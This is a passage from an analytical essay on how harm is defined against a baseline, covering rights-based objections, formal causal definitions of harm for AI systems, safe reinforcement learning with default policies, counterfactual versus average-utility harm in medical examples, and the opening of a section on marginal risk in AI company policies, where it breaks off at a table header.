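Tahzib illustrates how flexible the ban becomes. Raz held that we harm people by denying them what is due to them, and he argued that governments owe their citizens a range of valuable ways to live. A government that fails to provide that range therefore does harm. But an inquisitor could argue in the same way that people have an interest in salvation, so the government owes them protection from heresy and harms them by tolerating heretics. Tahzib suggests that the theory behind the rights must be at least minimally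 plausible, or must be faithful to people's original reasons for limiting interference. Both requirements exclude the inquisitor's argument, but neither comes from the idea of harm itself.

The charge depends on the third step, so a baseline that does not mention rights avoids it. Thomas Jefferson wrote that it did him no injury for his neighbour to believe in twenty gods or none, since it "neither picks my pocket nor breaks my leg". We can establish that a broken leg is a setback on a status quo baseline without a theory of rights. A minimum based on physical needs also avoids the charge. If starvation is harmful because of what it does to the body, the harm can be part of the case for a right to food. But if someone raises the minimum from 50 to 70 because 70 is what people are owed, the third step applies again. Tahzib objects that baselines without rights give the wrong verdicts in too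 many cases. On the counterfactual baseline, for example, a man who buys a coffee for someone and then drinks it himself has done harm.

A ban on harm can be useful even if the charge is correct. A law against theft presupposes rules about who owns what and cannot justify them, yet it still protects owners. Similarly, a ban on harm can enforce rights that people have defended on other grounds, such as autonomy or equal respect. *The Nature and Disvalue of Injury*, for example, defines an injury as the breach of a duty that the victim has a right to, states that this definition "obviously" presupposes a conception of rights, and then supplies one based on a person's status and well-being.

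Tahzib considers a related defence, that calling an action harmful is a convenient way to say that it violates a right recognised by every serious moral theory. This works for murder and assault. He expects it to fail in most disputes where people appeal to harm, such as those over offensive speech, because the theories disagree about which rights people have in those cases. His greater worry is that the word hides these disagreements, because someone who hears that an action is harmful will probably not realise that the claim may depend on a whole theory of justice.

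Publishing the list of rights along with the ban would address much of that worry, but people would still have to argue over what belongs on the list. Before 1870, a married woman's wages in England belonged to her husband. If she kept them from him, she left him worse off than the law entitled him to be, so on a baseline of legal entitlement she harmed him. The Married Women's Property Act 1870 gave her the wages, and taking them from her became the harm. The rule "harm no one" could have stayed the same throughout the reform, and neither side could have used it to show who should own the wages.

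## Default actions and default utilities in formal definitions

Two teams of computer scientists published definitions of harm for AI systems in 2022, and both leave the choice of default to whoever applies them. Richens and colleagues compare an agent's action with a default action. *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, by Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), compares a default utility with how well off the person ended up. Users have to choose the default before they can apply either definition, much as Parliament had to settle who owned a married woman's wages before anyone could work out who was harming whom.

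### Causal models

Both teams use structural causal models, which are lists of variables, each with an equation for calculating its value from its direct causes. Some causes are background factors that the model doesn't explain, such as a patient's genes. Once these have values, the equations determine everything else. To find out what would have happened after a different action, we work out what the background factors must have been, given what actually happened. We then replace the action and run the equations again with the same background factors.

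The main example in Richens and colleagues is the pair of treatments with equal recovery rates. Half of all untreated patients die. Treatment 1 cures 60 per cent of patients and does nothing for the other 40 per cent, half of whom recover anyway, so 80 per cent survive. Treatment 2 cures 80 per cent and kills 20 per cent. The model explains these rates by three independent background factors:

- Half of all patients are robust, which means that they recover without treatment.
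- 40 per cent are resistant to treatment 1 and recover on it only if they are robust.
- 20 per cent are allergic to treatment 2, which kills them even if they are robust. Everyone else recovers on it.

A patient who dies after treatment 1 must be resistant and not robust, so she would also have died without it. A patient who dies after treatment 2 must be allergic but may be robust, and there is a 50 per cent chance that she would have lived without it.

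That figure depends on the assumption that allergy and robustness are independent. The survival rates alone are also compatible with treatment 2 killing only patients who would have died anyway, or only patients who would have lived.

### Harm against a default action

Richens and colleagues define the harm of an action as the amount by which it leaves a person worse off than the default action would have. If the model leaves several possibilities open, they average over them:

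harm = average of max(0, U(default) − U(actual))

This is the common schema, with the baseline B set to the utility this person would have had under the default action. Benefit is the same formula with the two utilities swapped.

Before acting, an agent can calculate the expected harm and benefit of each option. Richens and colleagues prove that expected benefit minus expected harm always equals the expected utility of the action minus that of the default. Suppose recovery is worth 1, death is worth 0, and the default is no treatment, which half of patients survive. Two treatments each raise survival to 80 per cent, so both have a net benefit of 0.3. Treatment 1 has a benefit of 0.3, for the patients it saves, and a harm of 0. Treatment 2 has a benefit of 0.4 but a harm of 0.1, because it kills the 20 per cent of patients who are allergic to it, and half of them would have recovered untreated.

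An agent that maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments. To change this, Richens and colleagues have the agent maximise

U − λ × harm

where λ, the "harm aversion", is a number that the designer chooses. The agent then accepts an extra unit of harm only in return for at least 1 + λ units of benefit. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. Any λ above zero gives the same preference, which matches what doctors choose.

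Richens and colleagues applied the penalty to a model of the antipsychotic aripiprazole built from trial data, with a dose of zero as the default. The best dose was 19.3 mg a day when λ was 0 and 17.3 mg when λ was 100. A doctor who chose a dose somewhat below the one with the greatest average effect could cut expected harm by 90 per cent and lose only 2 per cent of the improvement in symptoms.

### Changing the default

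Suppose treatment 2 is the standard drug at a hospital, and the engineers who build its prescribing system make that drug the default. Richens and colleagues give no figures for this case, but their three background factors allow us to calculate them. Treatment 1 now harms a patient who dies on it and would have survived on treatment 2. Such a patient is not robust (probability 0.5), is resistant to treatment 1 (0.4) and is not allergic to treatment 2 (0.8). The expected harm of treatment 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.8 = 0.16. The harm of treatment 2 is 0 because it is the default. With λ = 1, treatment 1 scores 0.64 and treatment 2 scores 0.8, so the system now chooses treatment 2, even though it kills some patients who would have recovered untreated.

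The table gives the expected harm of each option relative to each default. The harms of the two treatments relative to no treatment come from the paper, and the other figures follow from the same model.

| Default action | Harm of no treatment | Harm of treatment 1 | Harm of treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No treatment | 0 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Treatment 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 0.16 |
| Treatment 2 | 0.4 | 0.16 | 0 |

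The 0.16 figure depends on the background factors being independent, but the reversal does not. If treatment 2 kills even one robust patient, that patient would have survived on treatment 1. Since both treatments save the same number of people, some other patient must survive on treatment 2 but die on treatment 1. When treatment 2 is the default, that death counts as harm done by treatment 1.

The choice of default would matter even more if the engineers forbade all expected harm instead of weighing it. If the default were no treatment, the system could give everyone treatment 1, but it could also leave everyone untreated, and half of them would die. If the default were either treatment, the system could give only that treatment.

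The default matters just as much in the paper's investment example. A woman invests $80, with an expected return of $100 and a standard deviation of $100. Her AI assistant can multiply the investment by up to 20, make a trade that adds $10 for certain, or cancel the investment and return her $80. An assistant that maximises her expected return multiplies the investment by 20. One that penalises variance never makes the trade, and if the penalty is large enough it cancels the investment, because it treats market losses as if it had caused them. Richens and colleagues propose penalising harm instead, measured against a default of leaving the investment alone. With this penalty, the assistant makes the trade that adds $10 once λ is above about 12.

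Suppose instead that the default is to cancel. Her baseline is then $80, and any return below that counts as harm done by the assistant, even if the market caused it. By the same formula, an assistant with λ = 15 would give her the money back, but it would make the clever trade if the default were to leave her investment alone.

Richens and colleagues also prove a result about objectives that depend only on actions, circumstances and outcomes, as those in standard machine learning do. Under mild assumptions, for any such objective, some change in how actions lead to outcomes will make the agent choose a needlessly harmful action, even if it retrains. An action is needlessly harmful if another action would have been at least as good for the person on average and would have done less expected harm. An agent that maximises U − λ × harm, with λ above zero, never chooses such an action. This is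 a strong argument for giving AI systems causal models, but it doesn't support any particular baseline, because the proof holds for whichever default action the designer chooses as the baseline for harm.

### Choosing the default action

Richens and colleagues give examples of defaults but no general method for choosing one. They observe that people who talk about harm usually have a default in mind. In one example, clinical guidelines require a doctor to give treatment 1, but he gives nothing and the patient dies. They take treatment 1 as the default, so the doctor's inaction has an expected harm of 0.3. In another, a passing bystander with no duty of care does not treat the patient, who dies. Here the default is no treatment, so the bystander does no harm. Both did the same thing, with the same effect on the patient, but only the doctor's inaction counts as harm because only he had a duty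 to treat her.

Richens and colleagues also use a default action to handle a well-known puzzle about golf clubs. Alice could give Bob a set of clubs, which would make him happy, but she doesn't. On the plain counterfactual comparative account, she harms him, because he would have been better off if she had. Most people would say that she merely failed to benefit him. Richens and colleagues get that verdict by making "Alice does not give Bob the clubs" the default, because she has no obligation to give him any. If she were a shop assistant and Bob had already paid for the clubs, handing them over would be the default, and keeping them would harm him.

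These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on a normative baseline. The definition's formula is counterfactual, yet a judgment about what Alice owes Bob determines which counterfactual it uses.

Duties don't always determine the default in the paper. In another example, a doctor follows the guidelines and gives treatment 2, and the patient dies of an allergic reaction. If the guidelines set the default, as they did for the doctor who gave nothing, the harm is zero. Richens and colleagues instead use no treatment as the default, because the question seems to be about the harm that the drug itself does. That is a reasonable reading, but the user has to know which comparison people intend before the formula can give the result they expect.

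### One causal model and two verdicts

A default action alone doesn't settle the case of Alice's robbery, since Eve would have robbed Bob if Alice had left him alone. Richens and colleagues therefore supplement "total harm", which includes all the effects of replacing the action, with a "path-specific" measure that leaves some of them out. Leaving out the effect of Alice's robbery on Eve formally holds fixed the fact that Eve didn't rob Bob, so the robbery counts as harm. They call this the "direct harm" of Alice's action.

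Richens and colleagues need both measures for a pair of cases about preventing something worse:

- Bob has $2. Alice sees that Eve, a more effective thief, is about to take all of it, so she moves first and steals $1. Bob realises that someone has robbed him, and Eve gives up.
- Eve has captured Bob and is going to torture him to death. Alice is too far away to stop her, but she can shoot Bob before the torture begins. She does, and he dies painlessly.

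In both cases, Bob's utility is 2 if nobody does anything to him, 1 if Alice acts and 0 if Eve does. The equations are also the same, so both cases have the same causal model. Yet most people would say that Alice harmed Bob when she robbed him, and Richens and colleagues accept the common intuition that she did not harm him when she shot him.

The paper gets both verdicts by using direct harm for the robbery and total harm for the shooting. Direct harm ignores Alice's effect on Eve, so Bob would have had 2 and ended up with 1, which makes the robbery a harm of 1. Total harm includes that effect, so he would have had 0 and ended up with 1, which means the shooting did no harm. Using either measure for both cases would give the wrong verdict in one of them.

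Richens and colleagues treat the shooting differently because Alice fired precisely to stop Eve from torturing Bob. The thief also acted when she did because of Eve, but she was after the money. The model has no variable for her motive or for Bob's right to his $2, so the user has to account for these by choosing a measure. Richens and colleagues accept that "Did Alice harm Bob?" has no single answer until someone specifies the kind of harm.

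### Harm against a default utility

Beckers and colleagues want causation itself to do more of this work. They start from a definition of causation by Halpern, which they adapt so that it always compares one event with another. A patient's taking a drug, rather than a placebo, caused her death rather than her recovery if three conditions hold:

1. She took the drug, and she died.
2. If she had taken the placebo, she would have recovered. In testing this, we may hold some other variables at the values they actually had.
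3. The cause includes nothing irrelevant. If the drug alone meets the second condition, "taking the drug and wearing a hat" is not the cause.

Allowing variables to be held fixed deals with cases like Alice and Eve. In one example, Batman dies of a heart attack a millisecond before he is hit by a cannonball that would have killed him anyway. The cannonball did not in fact kill him, since he was already dead. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the heart attack, he lives, so the heart attack caused his death.

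To get from causation to harm, they add a utility for each outcome and a default utility, d. An event harms a person if it meets two conditions:

- **H1:** the person's utility in the actual outcome is below d.
- **H2:** for some alternative event, the actual event rather than the alternative caused the actual outcome rather than a better one.

The event "strictly" harms the person if it also meets a third:

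- **H3:** the alternative, with nothing held fixed, would have left the person at least as well off as they are.

H1 is a threshold, and H2 is a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. This definition requires both, whereas Meyer's disjunctive notion requires only one. H2 matters when nobody can reach the default. If d is the utility of being healthy, a patient with an incurable disease who gets temporary relief from surgery is still below d. The surgery does not harm him, because no alternative would have led to anything better.

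In their own version of the golf-club case, Batman decides not to give Robin a set of clubs. They set the default utility d at Robin's utility without clubs, because nothing in the story suggests that he is entitled to expect any. H1 then fails, so there is no harm. But if Batman is a professional golfer, Robin is his loyal caddy, and Batman has bought him clubs at the start of every season, they find it plausible to set d at Robin's utility with clubs, in which case Batman harms him.

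The same reasoning applies to a diner who decides not to leave a tip. In the United States, waiters depend on tips for much of their income and almost always get them, so Beckers and colleagues set d at the waiter's utility with a tip and conclude that the diner harms him. In European countries where nobody expects a tip, they set d at his utility without one, so the diner does not harm him. They point out that the golf-club and tip cases have the same causal structure and can have the same utilities, in which case only d differs.

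In these examples, d follows what people can expect, and "expect" is as ambiguous here as in Nozick's case of the slave owner. Suppose that diners in an American city tipped most waiters but rarely tipped immigrants. A diner who left an immigrant waiter nothing would do no harm if the default were what usually happens to immigrant waiters, but he would do harm if it were what waiters are owed. Beckers and colleagues do not give a general method for choosing d, and they accept that reasonable people can disagree about it.

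### The car and the fence

Their main example for AI is a self-driving car that detects a stationary car ahead on a motorway. It could alert the driver, but the system allows him 10 seconds to react, and the cars will collide within 8 seconds. The car instead steers into the safety fence and injures him. If it had done nothing, the collision would have injured him much more severely.

Let the driver's utility be 1 if he is unhurt, 0.5 if his car hits the fence and 0 if it hits the stationary car. Beckers and colleagues first suppose that the manufacturer has limited the system to two options in such an emergency, steering into the fence or not intervening. They set the default utility d at 1, and the driver's 0.5 is below that, so H1 holds. H2 also holds, because the driver would be unhurt if we removed the swerve but kept fixed the fact that he did not hit the stationary car. The system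 therefore harmed him, but it did not strictly harm him, because not intervening would in fact have left him at 0. The manufacturer can say that the harm was justified.

The driver disagrees, saying that if the car had alerted him, he would have swerved into the oncoming lane and back without injury. To represent his view, we add a third option, alerting him, which leads to a utility of 1. Compared with that option, steering into the fence also meets H3, so the system strictly harmed him.

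Part of this dispute is about facts, such as the driver's skill. But the manufacturer decided which options the system had, and a model that includes only those options leaves out the comparison his complaint depends on. The default utility, d, is a separate choice. If d were set at 0.5, on the ground that nobody in such an emergency can expect to escape without injury, H1 would fail and the system would not count as having harmed him, even with the third option in the model.

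The definition by Richens and colleagues leads to the same disagreement, but through the choice of default action. If the default is not to intervene, steering into the fence has a harm of 0 and a benefit of 0.5. If the default is to alert the driver, and he is right about his skills, steering into the fence has a harm of 0.5.

### What each team says about the other

Beckers and colleagues object that, on the rival definition, an agent who performs the default action can never do harm. Suppose a doctor prescribes the standard medication and the patient has a very rare allergic reaction that is far worse than the original illness. The doctor clearly harmed the patient, although by accident. But the obvious default action is to prescribe the standard medication, which she did, so the harm is zero under that definition. A default utility d avoids this problem, because the patient's utility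 can fall below d whatever the doctor was supposed to do.

In their reply, Richens and colleagues say that the default action is only a point of comparison. Choosing it implies only that it is no worse than itself, not that it is harmless or morally preferable. To find out whether the standard medication harmed the patient, one can compare it with no treatment. This answers the objection when someone reviews a single case and can choose the comparison that fits the question, but it works less well for a rule that must guide a system before anyone knows what will go wrong. If a hospital sets the standard medication as the default in its prescribing system, the system will count every such prescription as harmless, even if it kills the patient.

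Beckers and colleagues also object that path-specific harm lets the modeller tailor the results, since nobody has explained how to choose the paths. Richens and colleagues reply that researchers measuring a treatment's effect must also specify a comparison and which effects to include. That is true, but a drug trial measures the size of an effect, which readers can judge for themselves, whereas calling something "harm" in a prohibition already implies that the agent must not do it.

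The opposite criticism is that using a default utility counts people as doing harm when they haven't. In an example from Richens and colleagues, a soldier is drowning while his officer stands on the riverbank. One enemy sharpshooter will shoot the soldier if the officer tries to rescue him, and another will shoot him if the officer doesn't. The officer stays where he is, and the soldier is shot dead. Nothing the officer could have done would have saved him. But d has to be higher than the utility of being dead, or the sharpshooter who killed him did no harm either. And if we hold fixed that the first sharpshooter did not fire, a rescue would have succeeded. The officer therefore meets H1 and H2. He also meets H3, since the soldier would have died after a rescue attempt too.

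They also extend the golf-club case. Alice has no obligation to give Bob a club and doesn't give him one. Unknown to her, Eve is planning to rob Bob and would not dare to if he were holding a club, but he isn't, and she robs him. The robbery counts as harm only if the default utility d is above Bob's utility afterward. But Bob would also have been better off if Alice had given him the club, so with d that high, she counts as harming him too. If the definition uses default actions instead, Alice's default is to keep her clubs and Eve's is to leave Bob alone, so only Eve harms him.

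This case shows how the two kinds of default differ. A default action is defined for a particular agent, so it can reflect what that agent ought to do. The default utility is defined for the person affected, here Bob. It can represent what he ought to have but doesn't specify who ought to provide it, so the causal condition H2 also includes people who had no duty to do so.

A default utility can also fail to count a theft as harm. Suppose Bob has $1, Alice hacks his credit card and takes $100, and a colleague gives him $100 out of pity. Bob ends up with the $1 he started with, so if d is $1, the definition implies that the theft did him no harm. For the full $100 to count, d would have to be at least $101, although Bob never expected to have that much. A defender could apply the definition just after the theft, when Bob was $100 down, but then someone would have to choose the moment as well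 as the default level, as with a status quo baseline.

Finally, the teams differ over how many alternatives to consider. Beckers and colleagues allow any available action to serve as the comparison. Their separate measure of the amount of harm, as Richens and colleagues describe it, compares the outcome with the best alternative for the person, up to a limit set by d. If d is the utility of recovery, treatment 1 harms the 16 per cent of patients who die on it and would have lived on treatment 2. Treatment 2 harms the 20 per cent who are allergic, except for those who would have died on anything else, which also comes to 16 per cent (0.2 × 0.8). A simple average over patients therefore gives the two treatments equal harm, which removes the doctors' reason for preferring treatment 1.

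Richens and colleagues consider this the wrong comparison for most medicines, whose risks researchers usually measure against a placebo. They allow that it may suit a doctor who can predict how each patient will respond, because we might expect such a doctor to choose the best treatment every time.

### Flexibility as a merit

The two teams agree that leaving the default open is an advantage. Richens and colleagues call the ability to choose the comparison "a feature rather than a fault". Beckers and colleagues say the same of default utilities, and note that anyone who calls an event harmful has to justify both the utilities and the default. Their position is close to Norcross's contextualism, except that the user states the comparison explicitly instead of letting the conversational context set it.

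Making the default utility d explicit helps people understand a disagreement about harm. Beckers and colleagues imagine a hospital that uses an automated system to find brain tumours. The system is more accurate than human doctors overall, but it misses an operable tumour that a human would probably have found, and the patient dies. His family compare what happened with the care of a human doctor. The hospital answers that using the system was the best policy and that the only fair comparison is with other outcomes under that policy. Both sides can agree on the causal model and the utilities, and under the definition their disagreement is then about d. Similarly, people who disagree about whether a doctor harms a patient in great pain by ending the patient's life may have different defaults in mind.

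A harm prohibition, however, needs a single default, and the people on the other side of the argument will have to live with it.

### Defaults in systems that learn

Vaskov, Schwarting and Baker (2024), in *Do No Harm*, adapted Richens and colleagues' definition of harm to vehicles that learn by trial and error in simulation. Designers of such systems often penalise a vehicle whenever it breaks a safety rule. But if a crash is already unavoidable, the vehicle can learn nothing from the penalty, and the training method used in the paper keeps raising penalties until the vehicle obeys the rule, which can disrupt training. Vaskov and colleagues therefore penalise the vehicle only when it breaks the rule by more than a default safe policy would have. The default might be to brake, which makes a collision less severe even when it can't prevent one.

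They chose a default action over a default utility because a default policy can be run in the simulator, whereas with a default utility, someone would first have to work out what utility was achievable from each situation in a moving system. The definition with a default utility is also harder to compute, because it requires a search through alternative actions and sets of variables to hold fixed. Beckers and colleagues expect this to be manageable because models of harm will usually be small. Richens and colleagues doubt that, since even their model of a single drug has a continuous range of doses.

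The default policies in the experiments were designed by hand. Suppose a vehicle skids off the road in a situation where simple braking would have done no better, but an expert driver could have kept control. The vehicle did harm if the default is the expert's driving, but not if it is simple braking. The choice of default policy therefore sets the standard of driving that other road users can count on.

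More recent papers also treat the baseline as an input. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* takes its default decision as given. In *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning*, the designer specifies in advance a reference action or policy and a ranking of the actions, for example by cost or severity. One such ranking covers responses to a misbehaving pupil, including expulsion, detention and tutoring.

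The opening example in *Counterfactually Safe Reinforcement Learning* has four patients who each receive either surgery or medication at two points in time. Operating on everyone both times gives the highest total outcome, 30, but surgery leaves the patient worse off than medication would in half of the cases. Operating the first time and giving medication the second lowers the total to 29 and the harm rate to a quarter. The harm rate uses medication as the reference action, so it counts only patients who do worse with surgery than with medication. Since surgery has the higher total the second time too, at least one patient must do worse on medication, but that loss would count as harm only if surgery were the reference action.

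The method also did well in a test on records of 8,916 synthetic HIV patients over 60 months. Without a penalty for harm, the learned policy had an average outcome of 6.06 and a harm rate of about 27 per cent. With the penalty, the harm rate fell to between 6.5 and 13 per cent and the average outcome to between 4.9 and 5.7, depending on the settings. The researchers sorted the drugs into four possible combinations, numbered 0 to 3, and measured harm against combination 0, without giving a reason for that choice in the main text.

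## Fixed baselines, moving baselines and doing without one

When a hospital measures harm against its standard drug and that standard changes, it must choose whether to keep judging new drugs against the old one or compare them with what its doctors now prescribe. Anyone who writes a baseline into a lasting rule faces this choice. A fixed baseline stays where it was when it took effect, while a moving baseline follows current conditions.

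A fixed baseline keeps the standard of one date, so it doesn't protect later gains. Suppose a rule written in 2026 forbids pushing anyone's health below 60 points, and by 2076 better medicine has raised everyone to 90. A change that took everyone back to 65 would not count as harm under the rule, although each person would lose 25 points.

A moving baseline would protect those 25 points, but it can allow a long decline in small steps. Under the current Title I rules, a school district guaranteed 95 per cent of its previous year's grant would have about 60 per cent of its original grant after ten years if it lost the full 5 per cent every year. With an 85 per cent guarantee and the full 15 per cent loss every year, it would have about 20 per cent. In both cases, the district would have received at least the guaranteed amount every year.

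People can also lower a moving baseline without noticing. In 1995 the fisheries scientist Daniel Pauly described how each generation of researchers took the fish stocks at the start of their own careers as normal, and so underestimated how far stocks had already fallen. He called this "shifting baseline syndrome". A limit meant to keep stocks at their normal level would protect fewer fish with each generation of researchers.

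If a moving baseline requires every change to leave a person at least as well off as the last one did, she can't end up worse off than when she started. But a rule for a hospital or an AI system covers many people, and usually nobody can predict how each of them will fare. The rule may then depend on how many people would do better and how many would do worse. Under such a rule, a series of acceptable steps can lead to an outcome that the first baseline would have ruled out.

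### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm: A Counter-argument*, show this with a hypothetical example of patients with latent tuberculosis, an infection that can later become active disease. Strong antibiotics cure half of the patients but cause nausea, and the other half don't complete the course and develop a highly resistant infection. Weak antibiotics have no side effects but cure only a sixth. The table lists the outcomes from worst to best, with the share of patients who have each one and the utility Sawant and Stensrud gave it for illustration.

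| Outcome | Utility | No treatment | Strong antibiotics | Weak antibiotics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 1 | 1/6 | – | – |
| Infection resistant even to strong antibiotics | 2 | – | 1/2 | – |
| Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | 3 | – | – | 5/6 |
| Latent tuberculosis | 4 | 5/6 | – | – |
| Cure with side effects | 5 | – | 1/2 | – |
| Cure without side effects | 6 | – | – | 1/6 |
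| Average utility | | 3.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |

Because these shares don't show how the same patient would have fared on a different treatment, we can work out only a range for how many patients would do better on one treatment than on another:

- **Strong antibiotics against no treatment:** The half whom strong antibiotics cure do better than they would have untreated. The other half do better only if they would otherwise have died, which applies to at most a sixth of all patients. Between 1/2 and 2/3 therefore do better on strong antibiotics.
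- **Weak antibiotics against strong:** The half who would develop the highly resistant infection on strong antibiotics do better on weak ones. So do any patients whom both drugs would cure, since weak antibiotics spare them the side effects, and these are at most another sixth. The range is again 1/2 to 2/3.
- **Weak antibiotics against no treatment:** Only patients who would have died untreated, or whom weak antibiotics cure, do better on weak antibiotics. Each group is a sixth of the total, and they may overlap. Between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients therefore do better with no treatment.

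Suppose a hospital adopts a new treatment whenever at least as many patients would do better on it as would do worse. Its standard of care starts as no treatment, then changes to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. Each switch passes the test against the standard it replaces. But if the hospital had kept no treatment as its baseline, it would have rejected weak antibiotics, because at least two thirds of patients do worse on them than they would untreated.

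Sawant and Stensrud attribute the result to the fact that a count ignores the size of each gain or loss. Escaping death in the first comparison counts the same as escaping nausea in the second. The verdict from the first baseline also ignores these sizes. Weak antibiotics prevent every death, so a doctor who cared mainly about survival might prefer the hospital's final choice to its starting point, even though most patients end up one step lower on the scale.

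Sawant and Stensrud constructed the figures to produce a clear cycle, but they show that it disappears only if a patient's outcomes under different treatments are perfectly negatively correlated. Similar cycles are familiar from games of chance. In *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Koch, Imai and Strzalecki (2026) use three lotteries with equally likely prizes: 2, 4 and 9 in the first, 1, 6 and 8 in the second, and 3, 5 and 7 in the third. The first beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the first, each five times out of nine.

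Giving extra weight to harm can stop the cycle, but only by keeping the hospital on its current treatment. If each harm counts more than twice as much as each benefit, the hospital rejects strong antibiotics, because at least a third of patients do worse on them and at most two thirds do better. It goes on treating nobody, and a sixth of its patients die. Richens and colleagues' penalty measures the size of each harm, but it has the same effect here. All three options have an average utility of 3.5, and only the default has zero harm, so whichever option is the default scores highest.

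### Ranking by average utility

Sawant and Stensrud recommend a different definition, "interventionist harm". A treatment is harmful in this sense if patients' average utility is lower on it than on the standard of care. Researchers can estimate each average from its own group in a trial, without asking how any patient would have fared in the other group.

The standard of care is still part of this definition, but it doesn't affect how treatments rank against each other. Suppose one drug has an average utility of 6 and another has 5. Against a standard of 4, they are better by 2 and 1. Against a standard of 7, they are worse by 1 and 2, so both count as harmful, but the first drug still ranks higher. A hospital that always chose the treatment with the highest average utility would not need a baseline, and it could never prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

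It would, however, need utilities. With utilities from 1 to 6, the three tuberculosis treatments tie at 3.5, and none of them is harmful in the interventionist sense. Sawant and Stensrud then try two other scales that keep the same order of outcomes:

| Outcome | First scale | Second scale |
|---|---|---|
| Death within a year | 0 | 0 |
| Infection resistant even to strong antibiotics | 3 | 1 |
| Infection resistant to weak antibiotics | 4 | 5 |
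| Latent tuberculosis | 5 | 8 |
| Cure with side effects | 9 | 9 |
| Cure without side effects | 10 | 10 |
| **Average for no treatment** | 4.2 | 6.7 |
| **Average for strong antibiotics** | 6.0 | 5.0 |
| **Average for weak antibiotics** | 5.0 | 5.8 |

Strong antibiotics rank first on one scale and last on the other. Choosing suitable utilities can produce any ranking of the three treatments, even though everyone agrees on the order of the outcomes from best to worst.

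The hospital needed only the order of the outcomes to count winners and losers. To compare averages, it also has to decide how much worse a resistant infection is than a latent one, and how that difference compares with the difference between a latent infection and a cure. A ranking by average utility therefore requires a full positive value specification. This might cover six outcomes for a hospital drug, but for an AI system with wide powers it would have to cover everything the system might bring about, for everyone affected, and include a way to add up gains and losses across people. It would also lack the stopping point that Dalrymple and colleagues wanted from a safety specification, because a higher average is always better.

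### What averages leave out

The computer scientists Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl defend counterfactual harm by arguing that averages leave out information a doctor needs. In "Personalized Decision Making" (2023), they describe a drug for a deadly disease. In a randomised trial, 49 per cent of men survive with the drug and 21 per cent without it, and the figures for women are almost the same. Outside the trial, where patients choose for themselves, 70 per cent of each sex take the drug. Among men, the survival rate is 70 per cent both for those who take it and for those who don't. Among women, 27 per cent of those who take it survive, compared with 70 per cent of those who don't.

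Combining the two sources shows what the drug does to individuals. The men who decline the drug and survive make up 21 per cent of all men (30 per cent times 70 per cent). According to the trial, only 21 per cent of men would survive without it, so they must all be among those who decline. The men who take the drug and survive make up 49 per cent of all men, which accounts for every man who would survive with it. So no man would survive both with the drug and without it. The drug saves 49 per cent of men and kills 21 per cent. The same reasoning for women shows that it saves 28 per cent and kills none.

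The trial averages make the drug look equally good for both sexes, yet it kills a fifth of men. Mueller and Pearl take this to show that a doctor who wants to avoid harm needs the counterfactual figures. A supporter of averages can reply that the additional data are useful without any concept of harm, since 70 per cent of men survive if they choose for themselves whether to take the drug, compared with 49 per cent if they all take it.

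That reply doesn't cover an unconscious man whose choice nobody knows. The averages favour giving him the drug, by 49 to 21. A doctor would withhold it only if she gave killing someone more than 2.3 times the weight of saving someone (49 divided by 21). The dispute is then about whether that weighting is reasonable. Koch and colleagues quote two critics, Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn, who call the counterfactual approach to such decisions "dangerously misguided". Others object that it relies on groups nobody can observe directly, such as patients who would die with the drug but live without it.

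Koch and colleagues argue that giving extra weight to harm can be rational. In their Russian roulette example, a player survives with a probability of 5/6 with one gun and 6/7 with another. Under a rule that values a rescue by the second gun half as much as a rescue by the first, the player should choose the first gun, which is absurd. They then apply the same numbers to a judge who can release an arrested person or set cash bail. If outcomes under the two decisions are independent, bail prevents a new arrest in about 14 per cent of cases and causes one in about 12 per cent. Here, though, the judge might reasonably give more weight to the harm the state does by intervening, and release the person, even though bail leads to slightly fewer arrests overall.

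Koch and colleagues also answer the charge that counterfactual harm leads to cyclic preferences. In standard decision theory, rational preferences satisfy four axioms set out by John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern. Preferences must be complete, transitive and continuous, and mixing both options with the same third one must not reverse a preference. They prove that weighing counterfactual outcomes is compatible with all four axioms, provided the preferences cover both what happened and what would have happened under each alternative. In the tuberculosis example, "strong antibiotics when the alternative was no treatment" and "strong antibiotics when the alternative was weak ones" are then different options, so preferring one treatment in each pair doesn't form a cycle.

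When all three treatments are available, they suggest comparing them together, which always produces a consistent ranking. But the order of two treatments may depend on which third one is included. The ranking can also be unattractive. Suppose the hospital scores each treatment by the average number of alternatives it beats, and a patient's outcomes under the three treatments are independent. Giving no treatment scores 1.11, strong antibiotics 1.00 and weak antibiotics 0.89, so the hospital would leave its patients untreated.

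The proof is a good reply to the charge that harm aversion is incoherent. It doesn't help the hospital that updates its standard after each trial, because its patients still end up on weak antibiotics, however consistently we describe the steps. Koch and colleagues hold that statisticians should find the best decision for given utilities, and that the utilities depend on the decision-maker's ethical judgments, preferences or legal duties. They don't claim that the proof settles which preferences to have.

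### Dropping the concept of harm

In "Doing Away with Harm" (2012), the philosopher Ben Bradley argues that moral philosophers should stop using the concept of harm and rely on clearer ones, because every existing account fails some important requirement. An account should, for instance, give the right verdicts in ordinary cases and explain why harm matters morally, without building moral judgments into the definition. The counterfactual comparative account has trouble with the case in which Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have, and accounts based on bad states have trouble with the theft of the rich man's car.

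Dropping the word "harm" would make little difference in Omar's case, because anyone who knows how he would have fared under each option can judge Dr Hale without deciding whether she harmed him. Contrastivists also want the comparison stated, but they still use the word "harm".

A rule for an AI system can also avoid the word "harm", but it still has to separate permitted actions from forbidden ones. It could rank actions by expected utility, which requires a full scale of values. Or its author could list results to prevent, such as death or a drug-resistant infection, and set a maximum probability for each.

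### Marginal risk in AI policy

AI companies choose between fixed and moving baselines when they judge how dangerous a new model is. A model's marginal risk is the danger it adds beyond what people can already do with other tools and models. If a chatbot explains how to grow a pathogen, its marginal risk is large compared with a library but small compared with a rival chatbot that does the same.

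The main documents are OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) and the version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July. OpenAI (2026) still described its framework as the foundation of its approach in May 2026. Both documents combine fixed comparisons with clauses that depend on competitors.

| Company | Clause | Comparison | Depends on competitors? |
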